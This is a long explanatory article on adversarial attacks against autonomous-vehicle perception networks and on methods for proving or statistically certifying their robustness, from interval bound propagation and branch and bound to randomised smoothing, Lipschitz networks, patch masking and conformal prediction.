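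*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that makes an object blend into the background when a network estimates depth from stereo images. In tests with a complete set of perception software for an autonomous car, the texture caused the software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

An error can be dangerous even if the attacked car doesn't hit anything. Rampazzi notes that sudden hard braking endangers the vehicles behind. But a braking command or a burst of acceleration on a test site doesn't show how often an attack would cause a crash, which would also depend on traffic, speed and how quickly a driver or a second sensor corrected the mistake.

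### Malicious use on public roads

Tesla said in 2019 that in many years it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of Keen Security Lab's research. McAfee wrote in 2020 that someone could feasibly use its attack to cause harm, but called the work "highly academic at this time". Dede and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks as of 2021. All three statements are at least five years old, and Tesla's covers only one set of experiments.

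A manufacturer might not recognise such an attack. Tape on a speed sign could be ordinary vandalism, and an attacker who shows a message on a removable display can take the display away afterwards. If a car brakes hard beside a striped fence, its recordings may show that it misjudged the distance, but they won't show whether someone caused the error deliberately.

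## How can a proof cover every input in a range?

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, because a verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead of single images. The fastest method takes little more computation than running the network, but it often fails to prove things that are true. Better methods prove more, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

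### The property to prove

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, define the property that verifiers of image networks usually check. The network computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. It is robust at an image x with the correct label c if

for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value,
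score of c at x′ > score of every other class at x′

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly weaker version, which requires only that x′ gets the same label as x. A network can meet this requirement by giving every input in the range the same wrong label. Certified accuracy, the figure most researchers report, counts an image only if the network labels it correctly and a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

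Checking the property means finding the smallest lead of the correct class:

smallest lead = minimum, over all permitted x′ and all other classes i, of
(score of c at x′ − score of i at x′)

If this number is positive, the network is robust at x. The six-weight network has only one output, so the equivalent test is whether y stays above 0.75.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the smallest lead cannot fall below. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound leaves it undecided because the actual smallest lead may be well above the bound.

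### Three attempts on the small network

Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of the input (1, 1) by up to 0.5, so x1 and x2 can each range from 0.5 to 1.5. The short formula y = x2 + min(x1, x2) shows at once that y is at least 1, but for a large network a verifier has to work through the layers.

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network:

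x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 3, so h1 lies between 1 and 3
x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1
y = h1 − h2 ≥ 1 − 1 = 0

This doesn't prove that y stays above 0.75. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which never occur together. The first requires the input (0.5, 0.5) and the second requires (1.5, 0.5).

A linear relaxation avoids part of this error by keeping track of how the hidden units depend on the inputs. The first ReLU is on throughout the range, so h1 = x1 + x2 exactly. The second is undecided, meaning that it is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. Between −1 and 1, its bent graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

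h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2
y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5

The last expression is smallest when both inputs are 0.5, which gives y ≥ 0.5. That is closer, but still no proof.

The third method splits the undecided ReLU into its two cases:

off (x1 ≤ x2): h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2 ≥ 1
on (x1 ≥ x2): h2 = x1 − x2, so y = 2·x2 ≥ 1

Every permitted input belongs to one of these cases, so y is at least 1 everywhere and the network always answers "stop sign". The same calculations work for other budgets:

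| Method | Lower bound on y | Value at ε = 0.5 | Provable for budgets below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 − 4ε | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Linear relaxation | 2 − 3ε | 0.5 | about 0.417 |
| Splitting | 2 − 2ε | 1 | 0.625 |

FGSM changes the answer at a budget of 0.625, so in this example splitting proves the network safe at every budget where it is safe. The other two methods fail to prove safety over a range of those budgets.

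### Why intervals loosen with depth

Interval propagation works in the same way for a layer of any size. With each range written as a centre and a half-width, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer's weights, to which the biases b add only a shift:

new centre = W × old centre + b
new half-width = |W| × old half-width

Here |W| is the table of weights with all minus signs removed. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The whole calculation takes about as long as two forward passes.

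Removing the minus signs makes the bounds loose, because changes that would cancel out in the real network add up in the calculation. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which restores a and b. (Biases can keep every unit above zero, so that ReLU has no effect.) The real ranges are the same after the two layers as before. But the calculation doubles the half-width of each interval at the first layer and leaves it unchanged at the second. After ten such pairs of layers, the calculated intervals are 1,024 times too wide, and a bound on the output would be useless.

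### Carrying lines instead of boxes

CROWN, a widely used method, extends the linear relaxation to deep networks. For an undecided ReLU whose incoming sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, it uses two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The calculation starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces each undecided unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the units one layer further back. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum follows from one formula:

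minimum = value at x − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

In the small network, the linear function is 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5. Its value at (1, 1) is 1.5, and 1.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5, as before. Changes cancel within the linear function before the method takes absolute values, so the pairs of layers that ruin the interval bounds do not weaken this bound. The method takes more computation because it also needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines.

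The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on this method, adjusts the lines by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. The bound is valid for any permitted α, so a poor choice can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one.

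Describing each ReLU separately limits how tight the bound can be, even with the best lines. In the small network, the upper line permits h2 = 0.5 at the input (0.5, 0.5), where the real h2 is 0. The upper line can't be moved down, because the ReLU reaches it at both ends of the range. As long as the calculation describes h2 only through the difference x1 − x2, the bound on y stays at 0.5, however long it runs.

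The way around this is to use the inputs behind the difference. Since x2 is never below 0.5, x1 − x2 is never above x1 − 0.5, and x1 − 0.5 is never negative. Hence

h2 ≤ x1 − 0.5
y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − 0.5) = x2 + 0.5 ≥ 1

One extra inequality proves the property without any splitting. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so a verifier can add only some of them. α,β-CROWN similarly adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude combinations of values the real network cannot produce.

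### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers usually combine such bounds with splitting, in a procedure known as branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole range of inputs. If it is high enough, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU and create two subproblems, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
3. Compute a new bound for each subproblem, and discard those where it is high enough.
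4. Split the remaining subproblems again, until none is left or a counterexample turns up.

Each split replaces a ReLU's bent graph with a straight one, so that unit no longer needs to be approximated. The split also restricts the inputs, which may fix other ReLUs in later layers. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can find the exact minimum.

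In the worst case, a verifier can discard nothing before that point. With n undecided ReLUs, it must then check 2^n combinations of on and off, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. A good verifier avoids most of these by choosing splits that raise the bound quickly.

Some verifiers split the input ranges instead. This works well for a network with five inputs, since halving each range produces only 32 smaller boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so halving each range would produce 2^3072 boxes.

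### Why no verifier is always fast

Katz and colleagues argued that the exponential growth is more than a weakness of current methods. They considered the general problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. If the output condition describes a wrong answer, such an input is a counterexample.

This problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method that always solved it in polynomial time could be adapted to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

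The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether one can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can evaluate the formula:

not a = 1 − a
a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
all n clauses are true when their outputs add up to n

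If at least one of a, b and c is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause outputs 1. If all three are 0, the clause outputs 0. A verifier that can determine whether this network ever outputs n can therefore solve the logical problem.

Network inputs can also be fractions, so the translation needs extra units that exclude them. For each input x and a tiny number t, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t. But x = 0.5 gives 0, so this condition doesn't exclude it. Requiring the sum to equal t would work, since only x = 0 and x = 1 produce that value. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the original proof, repaired them and confirmed the conclusion.

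Their version also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing among the combinations of on and off ReLU states. Once the correct state of every ReLU is known, linear programming can solve the rest in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so making a network shallower doesn't remove the worst case.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, such as those built to encode logical puzzles, so a trained sign classifier may be easier to verify. Verification has proved manageable for some networks with hundreds of ReLUs.

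### The aircraft networks

The best-known early test was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

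Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats the number entering a ReLU and the number leaving it as separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent. The program then corrects the inconsistencies one by one. If it has corrected the same ReLU five times, it splits that ReLU into two cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

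Reluplex fully proved only six of the ten properties that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* credits it with proving. Those six held on every network tested, and one of them requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved a seventh property on 41 networks but ran out of time on four others. It also ran out of time on the only network tested for an eighth. It found counterexamples to the remaining two. Engineers judged the counterexamples to one property acceptable, while those to the other confirmed an inconsistency that simulations had already revealed.

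The proofs were slow. Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours and 548,496 splits, although that is a negligible fraction of 2^300. Time also increased sharply with the budget. For one input, proving robustness took six seconds at a budget of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. These networks have only five inputs, while even a tiny photograph has thousands.

### Three families of verifier

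Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of program that combines a search through logical cases with a separate program for the arithmetic. SMT solvers are particularly good at learning from dead ends. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but the fifth split caused it, the solver can undo the last three at once. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, combines this kind of learning with bounds computed on a graphics processor.

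Mixed-integer programming instead turns each ReLU into a few inequalities and a switch d that must be 0 or 1. For the second hidden unit of the small network, the encoding is

x1 − x2 = h2 − s, with h2 ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
h2 ≤ 1 − d and s ≤ d

When d = 0, s is zero and the ReLU is on, and when d = 1, h2 is zero and the ReLU is off. An off-the-shelf solver can then search through the on/off settings of the ReLUs. If the solver temporarily allows d to be a fraction, the inequalities reduce to h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, the same line as in the linear relaxation. The encoding needs a limit on the sum entering each ReLU, and tight limits make the search much easier.

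In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu, allowing four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three, and the best of the four SMT solvers solved two. But every problem had a solution, so the comparison did not test how well the programs prove that no solution exists.

The strongest general tools are now branch-and-bound verifiers that run on graphics processors, such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition. Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem. The newer ones use CROWN-type bounds, which need less computation and which a graphics processor can compute for many subproblems at once. Each bound may be looser, but the verifier computes far more of them. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses an older method, mixed-integer programming,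 for smaller networks.

### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Better verifiers have not solved the problem for adversarially trained networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested one such network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. Many of the others may well be robust, but the verifier could not prove it in time.

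Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. For each training image, it calculates a worst-case loss from the interval bounds and adjusts the weights to lower it. The true worst case lies between two numbers that engineers can compute:

loss on the adversarial example found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand number, and early certified training lowered the right-hand one. Lowering the right-hand number forces the true worst case down too, but it also penalises any cancellation between hidden units, even when that cancellation is necessary. In the small network, removing h2 would leave y = x1 + x2, and the interval bound at ε = 0.5 would rise from 0 to the exact value of 1. But the network would then give the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which previously had different outputs. Networks trained only on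 interval bounds lose accuracy in much the same way.

Oddly, the loosest bounds are the most useful for training. Tighter relaxations react more abruptly to small changes in the weights, so gradient descent has more trouble improving them. Newer methods use a mixture:

training loss = (1 − κ) × loss on the adversarial example + κ × loss from the interval bounds

A small κ is often enough. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered κ, accuracy on clean images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval part was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

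The latest improvement is to train the new network with the help of a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. In CC-Dist, De Palma trains it to reproduce the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues train the new network to give adversarial images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives clean ones. Both methods keep the interval loss, so the new network remains verifiable even though the teacher is not.

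Melis and colleagues report that their method's certified accuracy is up to 5.4 percentage points higher than CC-Dist's, but they compared it with their own rerun of CC-Dist. Their lead over the best result they list from De Palma for the same task is about half a point.

### How much accuracy a proof costs

These are the leading results in the two papers, in percent, for networks with deterministic proofs. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained teacher:

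| Images | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Teacher, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | – | 40.4 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 46.8 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 40.3 |

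For these networks, certified accuracy is only one to four points below accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a perfect verifier would raise it by at most that much. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from training the network so that a verifier can handle it. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, such a network misclassifies almost half of all clean images. The leader on the early-2024 leaderboard misclassified only about 7%, but it was far larger and trained on extra images, so this comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to certification alone.

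The results also get worse with harder images, even at smaller budgets. With a thousand classes and a budget of 1/255, the best network in the table has a certificate for about one image in seven. All the ReLU networks in the table have only seven layers.

SortNet leads at 8/255 because of its different design, in which layers cannot enlarge a change. A change of at most ε in each pixel therefore moves every score by at most ε. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, a single forward pass is enough to certify the prediction. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255. But SortNet does worse than AD-CERT at the smaller budgets, with 56.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet. Another alternative, randomised smoothing, offers a statistical guarantee instead of a deterministic proof.

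### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

None of these verifiers depends on knowing what a hidden unit means. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge would help. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

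The researchers then worked out how the networks did this. In a transformer, attention sets how much each input contributes to the output. In these networks, attention grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the size of a number. The largest number therefore dominated, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and the network copied it to the output.

They used these findings to design 102 proof strategies. Each one calculates a guaranteed minimum for the share of all inputs that the network answers correctly. Four of them show the trade-off:

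| Proof | Arithmetic operations, approximately | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to group cases | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simpler approximations | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Because of how a one-layer transformer combines its inputs, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers must also be right on the original. This argument relies mostly on the network's layout and only a little on what it learned. The third proof uses much more of what the researchers found about the weights. It cuts the number of operations by another factor of about 16 but loses 25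 points.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy for much the same reason as interval propagation. To save time, they work out the worst case for different parts of the network separately, even when those worst cases cannot occur together. When two parts depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving most of that dependence into one part before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the third proof would guarantee only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation.

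Some proofs rely on the explanation that a single pattern describes the network's attention. The more closely a network fit this explanation, the higher the accuracy these proofs could guarantee, even among proofs of similar length. An explanation that is only roughly right can therefore give a short proof, but with a weaker guarantee.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that remained unexplained. When the researchers approximated each of several weight tables by its main pattern, the leftover errors were small. But a proof must cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way, so the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, it could be hard to prove things about a deep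 network even after researchers had understood its main mechanisms.

This is the most direct evidence that opacity makes proofs harder, but it has limits. The researchers designed the proofs from their own explanations, so their method created part of the link between understanding and proof length. They proved average accuracy over a finite list of about 17 million inputs, which is a different property from robustness around a photograph. They did not compare their proofs with branch and bound, and their networks had one layer of attention and no ReLUs.

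*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on the same method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It describes the method as useful mainly for grading explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a proof that takes less computation. Gross and colleagues left larger networks and more complex tasks to future research. They suggested that estimating how errors typically combine, instead of assuming the worst, might be one way around the compounding errors, though the result would no longer be a guarantee for every case.

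## Can statistical certificates reach networks that proofs cannot?

Randomised smoothing can be used on networks too large for branch and bound because it only needs the network to classify images, which can take a fraction of a second each. It runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of one image and derives a certificate from the classifications, without using the weights or the hidden activations.

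### Voting on noisy copies

The method turns an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. For each image, the software makes many copies and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee for this vote. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change to the image shorter than R alters the answer:

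R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The length of a change is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values), with each colour value scaled to run from 0 to 1.

An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but after a small shift the old and new clouds largely overlap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit on sensitivity: for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 2.33 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so the winning label keeps its majority up to a distance R of about 1.16.

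Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the more general form, which also uses the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p of the winner) − Φ⁻¹(p of the runner-up))

If the runner-up might have all the remaining votes, this reduces to the first formula. If several labels share them, the radius is larger.

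At (1, 1), the six-weight network still answers "stop sign" on about 99.4% of copies with noise of σ = 0.25 added, which gives a certified radius of 0.624. This is almost the full distance to the nearest input that changes the network's answer, (1, 0.375), which is 0.625 away. But the certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies, not the network on its own, so a car would have to take that vote for every camera image to benefit from it.

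### From a radius to a picture

A radius of 1.16 sounds large on a scale from 0 to 1, but a photograph has many colour values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, the Euclidean length is that amount times the square root of their number. The table compares this with the budget of 8/255 per colour value that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses:

| Image | Colour values | Change to each value that R = 1.16 covers, in grey levels out of 255 | Radius needed to cover 8 grey levels |
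|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 5.35 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.76 | 12.2 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 6,220,800 | 0.12 | 78.2 |

To reach a radius of 12.2 with p = 0.99, engineers would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, about five times the range from black to white. Changing the type of noise doesn't solve the problem, because Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise that guarantees a per-pixel budget for every base classifier has to grow with the number of pixels.

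Higher resolution helps a little if the object covers more pixels, because the network can then average the noise over them. A larger frame doesn't help if a stop sign 50 metres away is still only 21 pixels wide.

The certified Euclidean radius is also too small to cover most stickers. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside that radius.

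### The price of a vote

Nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. When all n copies get the same label, this bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance that the bound is too high. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
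| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Large radii therefore take a lot of computation even when the network gives the same answer for every copy. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, which took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 images, or at least 108 seconds per image. Certifying every image from a camera that takes 30 a second would require more than 3,000 such processors.

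At a confidence level of 99.9% (α = 0.001), up to one bound in 1,000 may be too high, so a camera that takes 108,000 images an hour could produce about 108 such bounds an hour. When a bound is too high, an attack may not exist, but nothing rules one out. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even this rate unsuitable where security is critical, and add that lowering it takes significantly more copies. But the increase can be modest when every copy agrees. Certifying p = 0.99 then takes 688 copies at α = 0.001 and 2,062 at α = 10⁻⁹.

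*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that calculating how noise spreads through a locally linear version of the network makes certification nearly ten times faster and raises certified accuracy. Real networks are linear only in pieces, so the resulting radius is not a strict guarantee unless the approximation error is bounded.

### Cleaning the copies first

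Networks trained on clear photographs do badly on noisy ones. Engineers can retrain them on noisy photographs or put a denoiser in front. The theorem applies to any function, including a denoiser and a classifier combined. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as the denoiser, and in 2022 reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

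Hedayatnia and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, which leaves

cleaned image = original image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise)

The last term can make the image unlike any of the classifier's training images. The researchers therefore used PGD-like steps to search for the noise that caused the most harmful errors, and trained the classifier on the results. They report that this improved on the best previous certified accuracy on ImageNet.

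Because the vote is slow, researchers often test on few images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An accuracy near 50% measured on 250 images has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### Networks built with bounded sensitivity

Engineers can also limit a network's sensitivity when they build it, as SortNet's designers did for per-pixel changes. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the network can enlarge any change to its input. For a classifier with several scores, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

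R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

The √2 is there because a change can lower one score while raising the other. As with SortNet, certification needs only one forward pass, and the certificate is deterministic as long as the software calculates L correctly.

The six-weight network has a single output, so the √2 is not needed. Each of its two layers can stretch a change by at most √2, so L is at most 2. At (1, 1), y is 1.25 above the threshold, and 1.25 / 2 = 0.625 is exactly the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer.

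For ordinary deep networks, the product of the layers' limits is far too large to be useful, and a big lead between the scores doesn't help if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer network has a lead of 10.2 on one image, but that lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

To keep L at 1, engineers usually make the weight tables orthogonal, or nearly so. An orthogonal table rotates or reflects the activations without changing their length. Some methods add a penalty to the training loss, which brings the tables close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that they are. Others calculate the weights from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives a permitted table. Hu and colleagues changed the training algorithm so that every step moves from one orthogonal table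 to another, apart from small errors that they correct regularly.

They also replaced convolutions. They proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image, perhaps with its sign reversed. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore shifts some of its channels sideways or up and down and uses orthogonal tables to mix them. The table gives its ImageNet results next to those of earlier networks, in percent:

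| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |

At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. LipNeXt's results appear to be the best deterministic ones on ImageNet so far. At the smaller radius, doubling the number of weights added less than a percentage point, although Hu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy keeps rising with size. With the help of synthetic images, the much smaller BRONet came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt.

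A radius of 36/255 is also very small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it allows each colour value to change by less than a tenth of a grey level. Four years earlier, smoothing had certified 71% of images at more than three times that radius, so the certainty and speed of Lipschitz networks still come with a large loss of accuracy.

They also exclude standard transformers. An attention layer multiplies parts of its input by each other, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the activations and has no upper limit. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing can be applied to standard transformers.

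### Masks against patches

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a certificate against stickers should limit the area that changes but not how much each pixel in it changes. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2022, does this by covering parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap enough that at least one hides the whole sticker, wherever the attacker puts it.

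The software classifies the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each mask that gave a minority label by adding every possible second mask. It returns the minority label only if no second mask changes it, and returns the majority label if no minority label passes this test.

If the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the final answer is correct for every patch of the assumed size, whatever is printed on it. The mask that hides the patch removes everything the attacker controls, so the label under that mask is correct. A wrong label under any other mask fails the test, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. With 36 masks, checking all single masks and pairs takes 666 runs of the network, regardless of how many weights it has.

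On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Road scenes are harder because a sign is small compared with the frame. In a 1280 × 720 picture, a square covering 2% is about 136 pixels wide, while a stop sign 10 metres away may be only 103 pixels wide. A mask large enough to cover the patch could also hide the sign.

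For object detection, ObjectSeeker (2023) runs a detector on many partly covered versions of the picture and pools the objects it finds. The pool keeps an object if at least one version covers the whole patch and leaves enough of the object visible. This method lowered performance on clean images by about 1%. The guarantee covers attacks that hide an object, but pooling doesn't remove objects that a patch makes the detector falsely report, and faking a sign may be the easier attack.

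### Bounding errors instead of labels

Planning software often needs a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, and can tolerate a small error. Conformal prediction estimates how large that error might be. Engineers run the perception network on calibration data with known answers, record the errors and sort them. With N errors and an accepted failure rate of α, the bound is the error in position

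(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. If it is 1.8 metres, the error on a new image will be at most 1.8 metres with at least 95% probability. This holds if the new image comes from the same source as the others, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

This works for any network, but the 95% is an average over all conditions. If fog makes up 4% of the calibration data, the bound can fail in fog every time. A drive also consists of many images. To keep total failures at 5% over 50 steps, engineers could allow each step a 0.1% failure rate, but that produces very loose bounds.

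In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tightened the bounds by dividing the track into regions. Their main test was a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. A neural network and a filter estimated the car's position and heading from 21 lidar readings, and a simple controller steered fully left or right. The team generated 4,000 five-second runs, apparently in simulation, and found that most of the perception error occurred near the corner.

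The researchers recorded the largest error in each region on each run and divided the 5% failure rate among the nine regions. They then calculated every position the car could reach if its errors stayed within the bounds, much as bound propagation carries ranges through layers. None of these positions was closer than about 21 centimetres to a wall. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time, above the 95% target because adding up the regions' failure rates tends to overestimate the overall rate. Calculating the car's possible positions took 212.5 hours. A coarser version took 73.7 hours and guaranteed a distance of nearly 20 centimetres.

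This guarantee covers a whole control loop, unlike any of the image certificates. But it depends on a known model of the car's motion, and the model used here ignores slipping and friction.

### An attacker chooses the next image

Conformal prediction requires that new data resemble the calibration data, not the training data. Geng and colleagues showed this in a simulation where a network estimated a car's position from images. They trained the network on sharp images but calibrated and tested it on blurred ones. The bounds still held in about 95% of runs because the calibration data included the blur.

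An attacker breaks this assumption by putting up a pattern chosen to cause a large error. The resulting image is not drawn at random, so its error will not take a random place in the ranking. Bhupathiraju's team made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away, which would make a bound of 1.8 metres worthless. Geng and colleagues did not consider an attacker.

Engineers could add attacked images to the calibration data, but the guarantee would hold only for attacks of the same kind and frequency. If attacks made up 3% of the data and the accepted failure rate was 5%, the network could fail on every attacked image and still meet the guarantee.

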